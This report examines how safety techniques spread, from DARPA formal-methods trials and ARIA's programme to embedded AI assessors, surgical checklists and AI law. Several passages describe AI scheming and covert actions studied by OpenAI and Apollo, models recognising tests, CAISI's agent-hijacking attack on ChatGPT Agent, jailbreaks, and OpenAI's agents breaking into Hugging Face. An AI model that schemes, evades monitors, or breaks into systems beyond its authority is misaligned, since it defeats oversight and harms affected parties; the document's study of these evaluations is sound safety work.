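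The US Air Force was the first to choose a system, the MQ-9 Reaper drone made by General Atomics. Testing a typical software upgrade can take 12 to 18 months, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). If formal methods find faults while engineers are still writing the code, the Air Force may get its upgrades sooner. That would give the programme a visible benefit every year, much as fuel and engine savings did for airlines that analysed flight data.

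The Air Force chose the MQ-9 because it expected fewer technical and cultural barriers there. That choice is sensible for a first attempt, but it may make the methods look cheaper than they would be for a contractor with older software or reluctant staff. DARPA was also planning projects with the Army, the Navy and NASA, which could show how much the cost varies.

In the May 2026 presentation, Shull says the Capstone projects run from 2025 to 2028 and are still gathering evidence. A separate Pentagon assessment in 2025 found that formal methods had improved cost, quality and schedule in one purchase, but Shull does not say by how much.

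### Smaller projects with an attack at each end

DARPA also set up an Accelerator for 18-month projects. Each team combines specialists in formal methods with a defence company, which must be working on a system that matters to the military. According to DARPA's answers to companies' questions (DARPA, 2025), the agency signs the contract and pays fixed sums as the team reaches agreed milestones. This caps public spending, but the team would also have to record its hours to show how much work adoption took.

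The terms divide ownership much as HACMS did. DARPA does not expect to receive the company's confidential information about its system, and the tools keep their existing licences. In return, the government wants unlimited rights to the documentation and lessons from the project, and each team must write at least one chapter of the guide. DARPA looks less favourably on proposals that use commercial tools, because other companies would have to buy licences for those tools to copy the work.

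A government test team attacks the system before and after the changes, and a company cannot substitute results from its own earlier red team. DARPA expected the first attacks around March 2026. Projects that began on schedule in December 2025 would finish in mid-2027.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the testers in the first attack look for flaws partly with the same tools that the team will use to remove them. A flaw that those tools cannot detect may escape both attacks, making the tools look better than they are. DARPA reduces this problem by having the testers use widely available tools as well. Second, any competent team would fix some flaws after receiving a list of them. To measure what formal methods add, DARPA would need a second team with the same list, the same time and only ordinary methods. The Pentagon does plan to compare the cost-effectiveness of formal methods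 and other approaches to security.

### Starting with less than a full proof

A company may be more willing to adopt formal methods if it can start with the cheaper ones. Shull's presentation proposes five levels, each with a specific requirement that the government could write into a contract.

| Level | What the contractor delivers |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's structure, extracted automatically from the software |
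| 2 | Descriptions of every valid input at each point where data enters |
| 3 | A certificate that the software is free of memory errors |
| 4 | Models of the system and proofs of particular properties |
| 5 | A specification of correct behaviour and proofs of security against defined threats |

Many programmes could benefit from the lighter levels without hiring a proof specialist. Stating what each level delivers also helps with the problem Redwood Research raised, that developers get credit mainly for safeguards outsiders can check. The Pentagon had not adopted the proposal by May 2026, when DARPA's *RFI* (2026) asked companies how to match levels of resilience to cost and need.

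The first step can require very little. A team working on a later DARPA programme took the same first step as Boeing, running existing drone software unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, and completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones.

### ARIA's change of plan

In 2024, ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme initially planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models and proofs to keep other AI agents within safe limits. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), an ARIA call for proposals, offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to prepare uses in fields such as energy, transport and health care. ARIA sought both product developers and organisations that might use the products, though they did not have to apply together. The teams would own what they made.

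This first phase paid for preparation, such as studying customers' needs, collecting data and writing test problems. For example, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in medicine supply. A second phase, for which the call gives both £8.2 million and £8.4 million, was to pay two to four teams to build working products. ARIA hoped at least one operator would be using such a product in its everyday work by 2028.

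ARIA cancelled the second phase. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan depended partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. AI advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and the agency concluded that the hypothesis was false. The programme's director, Ammann, writes in a May 2026 statement of its aims, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA had already moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

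ARIA turned its applications work to cybersecurity because AI was making attacks easier and HACMS had shown that verified software could resist them. In 2024 it had excluded verified software from the call because experts already considered it possible and valuable. Two years later, the problem was producing enough of it. Ammann expects AI to help by writing proofs that would take people too long, which could also ease the shortage of specialists that held back HACMS. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had started HACMS, so the agency's confidence in it is not an independent endorsement.

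Critics of political spending on demonstration projects would probably approve of the cancellation, since ARIA stopped before paying for products whose purpose had changed. But it hurt teams that had spent a year preparing for a second phase. The existing projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few, but a company that has seen a funder change its plans may ask for a firmer commitment next time.

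ARIA's current call offers larger awards, of £2.5 million to £3.5 million, to each team that builds security-critical software with computer-checked proofs, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a central red team attacks each system. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter and was due to notify the latest applicants on 30 November 2026. The whole programme is due to end in December 2027, which would give teams chosen in that round time for about seven cycles.

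Frequent attacks should reveal faults sooner than DARPA's two widely spaced ones. But ARIA does not require a team to include an organisation that will use the software. It considers whether applicants could get their work into large-scale use, for instance through a partnership or a new company. A team could therefore build an excellent component before it starts looking for an adopter like Boeing.

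### An AI company as the host

A funder could use the same arrangement to bring an outside safety technique into an AI company. The funder would pay for putting the technique into the developer's own system, and the project would count as a success only if the technique stayed there. By contrast, research grants such as those from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund can produce a technique, or evidence that it works, without any developer agreeing to use it.

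To protect the developer's secrets, the technique's makers could work on an openly available model, as the HACMS researchers did with the quadcopter. The developer's engineers would then apply the technique to the company's private model, with the makers available to advise. A red team could attack the private model before and after, while the engineers measured wrongful refusals, delay and computing costs. The funder would publish those figures and the lessons, but not the model or details of any remaining weakness.

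Money would probably matter less to a leading AI company than to a small defence supplier. An award of £3 million is small beside the cost of running a popular model, so the company would be drawn mainly by the specialists' time and an evaluation that outsiders believe. The funder might also have to pay the method's makers to stay through several model updates, since engineers have to recheck some safeguards, such as activation probes, after each one.

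## Shared testing and outside assessors

A developer that reads about a rival's successful safeguard needs to know whether it also works when others use it. In the earlier invented example, a company adopted a technique without waiting for others because the technique had passed an independent test in a similar setting. Shared testing, in which developers, governments or outside specialists examine systems together or examine each other's, could provide such evidence.

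Most shared testing of AI examines models, but a developer deciding whether to adopt a safety technique needs a test of the technique itself. Suppose an outside tester finds that a chatbot refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon. That result is useful to the chatbot's customers, but another developer can't tell from it whether the refusals come from a filter, the model's training or its lack of knowledge about weapons. To measure the filter's effect, the tester would have to attack the same model with the filter on and off, and also record what the filter cost to run.

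OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, made a comparison of this kind in 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming (pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else) before acting. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But Apollo had helped to develop the method as well as test it, and part of the fall may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. A developer with a different model would also have to repeat the work.

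### Testing clean-up methods on military land

Since 1995, the US Department of Defense's Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP) has paid for trials of new ways to clean up pollution or save energy, usually on military sites. The techniques may come from companies, universities or government laboratories. The department is also a likely adopter, because it has its own clean-up bills to reduce.

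Before fieldwork starts, the team writes a plan stating its performance objectives, the data it will collect and the result that would count as success. The programme has to approve the plan, which makes it hard for a team to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. Afterwards the team writes a full technical report and a shorter cost and performance report for the people who manage contaminated sites. The shorter report compares the results with the objectives, breaks down the cost, explains what would raise or lower it elsewhere and describes practical problems. Site managers can use the breakdown to estimate the cost at their own site instead of relying on the test site's total.

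The programme's trials of methods for finding buried munitions gave developers even less control over the results. Most of the metal that crews dig up on old firing ranges is harmless scrap. From 2007 the programme tested sensors and software that were meant to distinguish scrap from munitions before anyone dug. Crews excavated the test areas, but the analysts saw what they found for only a small training sample. The analysts ranked the remaining objects by how likely each was to be dangerous, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, scored the rankings, so no analyst could quietly drop a bad result.

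The programme repeated the exercise on sites with different terrain and munitions, and the department later began accrediting contractors to use the method on its clean-up projects. The accreditation is good evidence of adoption, but this is one favourable case, and the organisation that paid for the tests could also require the method in its own contracts.

From 1995 to 2014, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran Environmental Technology Verification, a scheme for testing commercial products. Vendors volunteered their products and paid a growing share of the cost. Buyers, regulators and vendors helped write the test protocols, and an independent organisation ran the tests. The EPA published the measured performance of several hundred products without ranking them or setting a pass mark. The EPA's evidence on uptake is weaker, because its case studies often calculated benefits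 from an assumed market share. The method did spread, however, and in 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for it.

A similar scheme for AI safeguards could publish a filter's miss rate, wrongful refusals and compute use on several models, and let each developer decide whether the results were good enough.

### Singapore's testing pairs

In February 2025 Singapore began a Global AI Assurance Pilot that matched organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the pilot. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed it. The firms had to test the whole application, including the data and other software connected to the model.

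AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes tests of generative AI applications involving 17 deployers and 16 testers from Singapore and eight other places. Twelve applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for outside users, and most had a person checking the output. Deployers chose which risks to test for, and were most interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and harmful content.

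Off-the-shelf tests were rarely much use, except for checking whether public applications produced harmful content. Most pairs built their own test data, and many added red-team attacks or simulations of unusual cases. People graded some answers and language models graded others. Participants found the model graders fast and adaptable but thought they needed careful design and regular comparison with human judgements. The foundation advises testers to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answers, especially when an AI agent acts on its own.

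The pilot tested products, so it can show that a hospital's chatbot gives unsafe advice without showing which safeguard would fix it. Its experience with test data still matters for choosing a technique, because if a bank and a hospital each need their own test, they can learn only a little from a filter's score on a standard one about how it would work for them. The foundation's summary gives no prices, but testers need experts' help to write new test data, which suggests that much of the cost recurs with every application.

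Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent "sandbox" in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* reports that the scheme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. That is 13 more applications than the pilot's 17, so growth has been modest. One reason may be that tests are admitted only if they add to what the organisers already know. The sandbox also does not give regulatory approval, so it does not directly help companies get a licence to operate.

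In one of the latest pairs, Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital look up diagnoses, treatments and doses. Guardrails AI also sells safeguards. A tester that sells safeguards can help a customer fix a fault quickly, but it also profits from finding one. In May 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation programme for testers, which could give buyers some assurance that testers are competent and independent.

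### Two rivals exchange tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run. The exercise therefore mainly tested the models and showed little about how well either company's filters worked.

Anthropic tested for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine safety tests. According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved much like Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 caused concern. Most, and possibly all, of the models other than o3 flattered users to some extent. In OpenAI's tests, Claude models were good at deciding which instructions took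 priority, and they often declined to answer when they might have been wrong. VentureBeat reported that models that reasoned step by step generally resisted jailbreaks well.

A rival has a stronger motive than the model's maker to look for faults. It could also exaggerate them, but here the companies had tested each other's models, and each knew the other was about to publish its results. Anthropic said comparing notes was also useful because there are so many ways to design a long, realistic test scenario that one research team will miss productive ideas.

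Changes of practice are hard to trace to the exercise. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, released after the tests, did better on flattery, made-up facts and misuse. But Anthropic had not tested GPT-5, and OpenAI had its own reasons to work on those problems, so the improvement can't be credited to the exercise. An exchange that depends on goodwill between two competitors can also easily lapse. In the month the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use.

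The companies also did not measure the effect of each other's safeguards on their own models, such as an OpenAI safeguard on Claude or an Anthropic safeguard on GPT. That comparison would have helped most with adoption.

### Government testers

The US government's testing began with voluntary agreements that its AI Safety Institute made in 2024 to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before and after release. The institute's first joint test with its British counterpart, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly measured what the model could do. For example, FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 36% of the apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. The testers also tried jailbreaks, which drew out "answers that should have been prevented".

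By the following year the testers were spending more time on safeguards. The American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two new security flaws that at first looked useless because other protections blocked them, then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes joint attacks on the company's protections against biological misuse, with quick exchanges so that the company could fix what the testers found.

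These attacks tested safety techniques only as OpenAI had installed them. OpenAI learned what to repair, and its competitors learned how separate protections can fail in combination. Another developer would still need to know how much each protection contributed and what tradeoffs it involved.

In May 2026 CAISI extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. One group of testers can now examine several developers' systems, which no developer can do. A government can also test for dangers that depend on secret information, such as details of weapons. The agreements remain voluntary, and what CAISI learns helps other companies only to the extent that the government and the developer allow it to be shared.

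### Assessors inside the companies

Most outside testers have worked by sending requests to a model, much as a customer would. They can't see how the company trained the model, how staff use unreleased models or whether an internal monitor catches misbehaviour. An embedded assessor works inside the company and can ask for that information.

Outside assessment gained some urgency in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from another organisation investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the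 article takes these limits from the investigators' own report. Amodei and Altman made their promises of employee-like access in September, and both companies also agreed to independent assessment under the White House accord.

Anthropic's arrangement began in October with six METR employees, who have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the design could leak, because the assessors may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

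Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Other assessors have less access. Those on the lowest of three tiers investigate a narrow topic and need approval to publish, while those on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started on the lowest tier with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

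OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four assessors. Their work is much shorter and narrower, but more of it concerns particular safety techniques.

| Assessor and host | What it examines | Model or technique? | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Mostly models and practices | Narrow redactions, no veto |
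| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Both | Redactions, and limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model, with a test of monitoring still under discussion | Redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Technique | Redactions, and nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
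| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Puts a technique to use | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but publishes lessons |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when staff use the model, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. Several developers rely on monitoring this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a clear answer to the last question would help them judge how far to trust that safeguard.

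Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is checking a different kind of safety technique, the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and cheating. Its six-week pilot was due to start in early December. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a confirmatory assessment, because the outsider examines how the developer reached its conclusion instead of applying new methods. Transluce may also use some of its own tests. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed a kind of deception, other companies that use similar tests would have a reason to check theirs.

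Goodfire's work is closer to the DARPA projects, in which the makers of a method helped an adopter use it. Goodfire makes tools for reading a model's internal workings, and its researchers will use them to watch training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. This arrangement makes Goodfire a poor judge of its own tools, but if OpenAI's engineers keep using them after the pilot, that would be real adoption.

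None of the announced assessments includes anything like an ESTCP cost and performance report. An assessor might establish that a monitor catches most sabotage attempts but not record how much delay it adds, how much computing it uses or how many engineers maintain it.

### What the host still controls

An assessor can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists two requirements for assessors: expertise and independence, with independence meaning that they don't own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to models and let it use them for free. Transluce is also working unpaid, with OpenAI covering the computing costs.

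Accenture's AI business, Faculty, has a commercial arrangement with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that hopes for years of this work has a reason not to annoy its client, even if nobody asks it to change a finding.

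An assessor that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, which it can justify as a security check, and decides whether to grant requests for more information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses these terms and states that they are not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

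Apollo's terms show how a restriction can seem reasonable and still limit what an assessor can report. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Suppose one of them mentions that engineers often switch off a monitor. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found separate evidence. Without either, Apollo could report OpenAI's refusal to confirm and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not tell readers about the monitor.

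Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot access Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and says that conversations with employees reveal an outsider's blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, calling Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

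The objection has some support from Apollo itself. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to conclude firmly whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

Publication rights matter to adopters for a statistical reason. In the earlier example, a company would adopt immediately only if it thought a technique had more than a two-thirds chance of working, and a pass from a good tester raised the chance to 0.75. Suppose instead that the technique's maker commissions two such tests, whose errors are unrelated, and publishes only a pass. Of the 40 techniques in every 100 that work, 99% would pass at least once. So would 36% of the 60 that don't. The chance that a technique with a published pass works is then

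39.6 ÷ (39.6 + 21.6) ≈ 0.65,

and the company goes back to waiting. A favourable report is worth more if the assessor could have published an unfavourable one.

By this standard, the terms improved during 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. In October Anthropic gave up any veto. In November METR published two reports on Anthropic, from work separate from the embedded programme, and concluded in one that the company's public risk report had understated how much its development was speeding up. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. An Anthropic co-founder conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could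 help others go faster.

Readers can therefore learn that an assessor disagrees with a company without being able to judge who is right. METR tries to reduce this problem by commenting on the redactions. For example, in a March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) assessed how much the company had removed and whether its public reasons were sound.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before the findings were published. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit the next day. But if the finding is that a widely used type of safeguard doesn't work, a long delay leaves other developers relying on it.

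GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. The assessments would begin with monitoring of AI agents inside the company, limits on what those agents may do, and model alignment. The first two are safety techniques, and regular assessments would show whether they still worked after each new model, which a six-week visit can't do.

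### What competitors may share

Developers in the Frontier Model Forum can already share some safety information privately under its agreement on threats and vulnerabilities. A member that discovers a new jailbreak can warn the others before attackers use it on them, but apparently doesn't have to share the safeguard it built in response or what that safeguard cost.

Competition law is one reason for AI developers to be careful about shared testing. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging jailbreaks is unlikely to raise prices or keep products off the market, but exchanging launch dates or customers' prices might. The legal risk is greater if companies agree to delay releases, or to adopt an expensive safeguard and pass its cost on to customers. A good motive isn't a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering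 society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe structures.

Companies can use an agreement to share safety technology to delay its adoption. In the 1950s the main American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay the equipment, since no company could gain an advantage by being first. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to end the agreement. This is an argument for AI companies to share test results and finished safeguards while each remains free to develop and release better safeguards before its rivals.

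US antitrust law leaves room for joint research. Since 1984, research ventures that notify the government have faced smaller damages if they lose an antitrust case. A 2004 law gave similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies taking part in them. Joint trials of a safeguard would be among the easier forms of cooperation to defend if the developers published the results and did not agree to raise prices or hold back products.

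In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, it said the talks followed a July proposal by Hassabis for a US standards body modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver from antitrust rules. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought the companies didn't need one. Anthropic and Lehane may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind, because a waiver matters much more for a joint slowdown than for a shared test.

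Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, describes talks about safety cooperation, not an agreement to halt development. It reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption, which has since been added to the annual defence bill. The exemption would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As described, it would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a danger, but would not clearly cover an agreement between developers to adopt the same safeguard.

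## What keeps a technique in use after the money ends

An outside funder usually pays to install a technique, but the company has to keep paying to run it. Engineers must recheck an activation probe after each model update, for example, and a filter uses computing power on every request. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year to run and saves the company $2 million a year in expected losses. A grant that covered the whole cost of installation might persuade the company to install it. But keeping it would cost the company a net $1 million a year, so the company would probably drop it once the grant ended.

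The company could also keep the technique in name but run it badly. It might raise a filter's alarm threshold until customers stopped complaining, or leave a monitor running but cut the staff who read its alerts. This saves much of the running cost, and the company can still tell customers and regulators that it has the safeguard. Such neglect is also harder to detect, because a survey of adoption would count the safeguard as a success.

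### A checklist in eight hospitals

The surgical safety checklist is an unusually well-documented example of a technique that spread quickly and may then have suffered from neglect. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, the timing of antibiotics and a count of sponges and needles.

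In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over one week to one month, and then followed another 3,955 patients. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% (about 56 patients) to 0.8% (about 32), and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

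The hospitals had a lot of help beyond the printed sheet. Each had a local researcher in charge, the support of its administrators and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each hospital where its existing practice fell short, supplied a training video and visited in person. They also worked in only one to four operating rooms per hospital.

The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the checklist. One likely cause is that the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. But complications also fell where the measured steps hardly changed. In one hospital, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped.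 Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

### Ontario's 101 hospitals

Governments acted quickly on this result. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, but it did not require formal team training first.

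*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the province's health records to compare two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist and the other beginning three months after. The comparison adjusted for differences in patients' age, health and type of operation.

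| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7,688 patients | 215,711 operations |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |
| Help with the checklist | Visits, training and feedback from the researchers | Varied, with no required team training |
| Evidence of use | Researchers tracked six safety steps | Hospitals reported their own use |

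The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant. The odds of death were 9% lower after hospitals introduced the checklist, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. These figures are consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one as large as in the first study. A real drop of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 64 fewer deaths every three months in Ontario.

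### Neglect, timing or an inflated first result?

One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, most health professionals described incomplete and inconsistent use, and several said colleagues marked checklists as complete when they were not. Colorado's hospitals also reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey found inconsistent use, as Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) note in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

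At a Dutch hospital cited by Urbach and colleagues, the benefit of the surgical checklist seemed to depend on teams completing it in full. After the checklist became mandatory, they did so in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for those patients and did not fall for the others. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, though, because teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger.

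In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, four critics of the Ontario study argued that Urbach and colleagues had measured the results too early, before teams had learned to use the checklist well. Two of the critics had led Toronto's part of the eight-hospital study. But Haynes and colleagues had begun collecting their results in the first week of use. The critics also argued that Ontario's many minor operations hid a benefit for patients at higher risk. This concern is reasonable, since about 61% of the Ontario operations were on patients who did not stay in hospital, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study. Among patients who did stay, however, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either.

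The critics also misread the p-value of 0.07 as 93% confidence that 70 people had died because surgeons did not use the checklist. It means that a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the checklist had no effect, not that there is a 7% chance the checklist had no effect.

Urbach and colleagues thought the first study might have overstated the benefit, either because of the Hawthorne effect or because outcomes were already changing. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish it. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large effects either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist covering the whole hospital stay.

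Later evidence suggests that the checklist helps patients, but the benefit depends heavily on how hospitals introduce it. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, randomised the order in which surgical departments started using it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In Scotland, where every hospital had local champions and continuing monitoring, the surgical death rate had been flat for three years and then fell by about 0.06 percentage points a year. The whole fall cannot be attributed to the checklist, because it was part of a wider safety programme.

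*Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes a voluntary twelve-part programme for South Carolina hospitals. Each hospital's leadership team had to include both executives and clinicians. In the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, deaths after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while in the state's other hospitals they rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme may already be better managed, so part of the gap probably reflects which hospitals finished it.

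A company's statement that its filter is running on 100% of traffic would be the AI safeguard equivalent of Ontario's reports. A regulator would learn more from a new round of attacks on the live system, because loosening the filter's threshold would raise the miss rate without changing the share of traffic it covers.

### Legal duties

A law can penalise a company for dropping a safeguard and, if someone checks, for neglecting it. In the earlier example, a company declined a $10 million filter because the filter was worth only $6 million to it. An expected penalty of more than $4 million for going without the filter would change that decision.

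California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. In the example, one such fine would not be enough to keep the technique in use, although a violation could also drive away customers or help people who sue the company. The law leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, so a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less as well as by keeping its promises.

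The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must, for example, define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, so a 1% chance of that fine would add $9 million to the expected cost of going without the filter.

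Most of the evidence that these laws changed companies' behaviour is about timing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The laws seem to have improved the documents, but it is too early to know whether the safeguards behind them work better.

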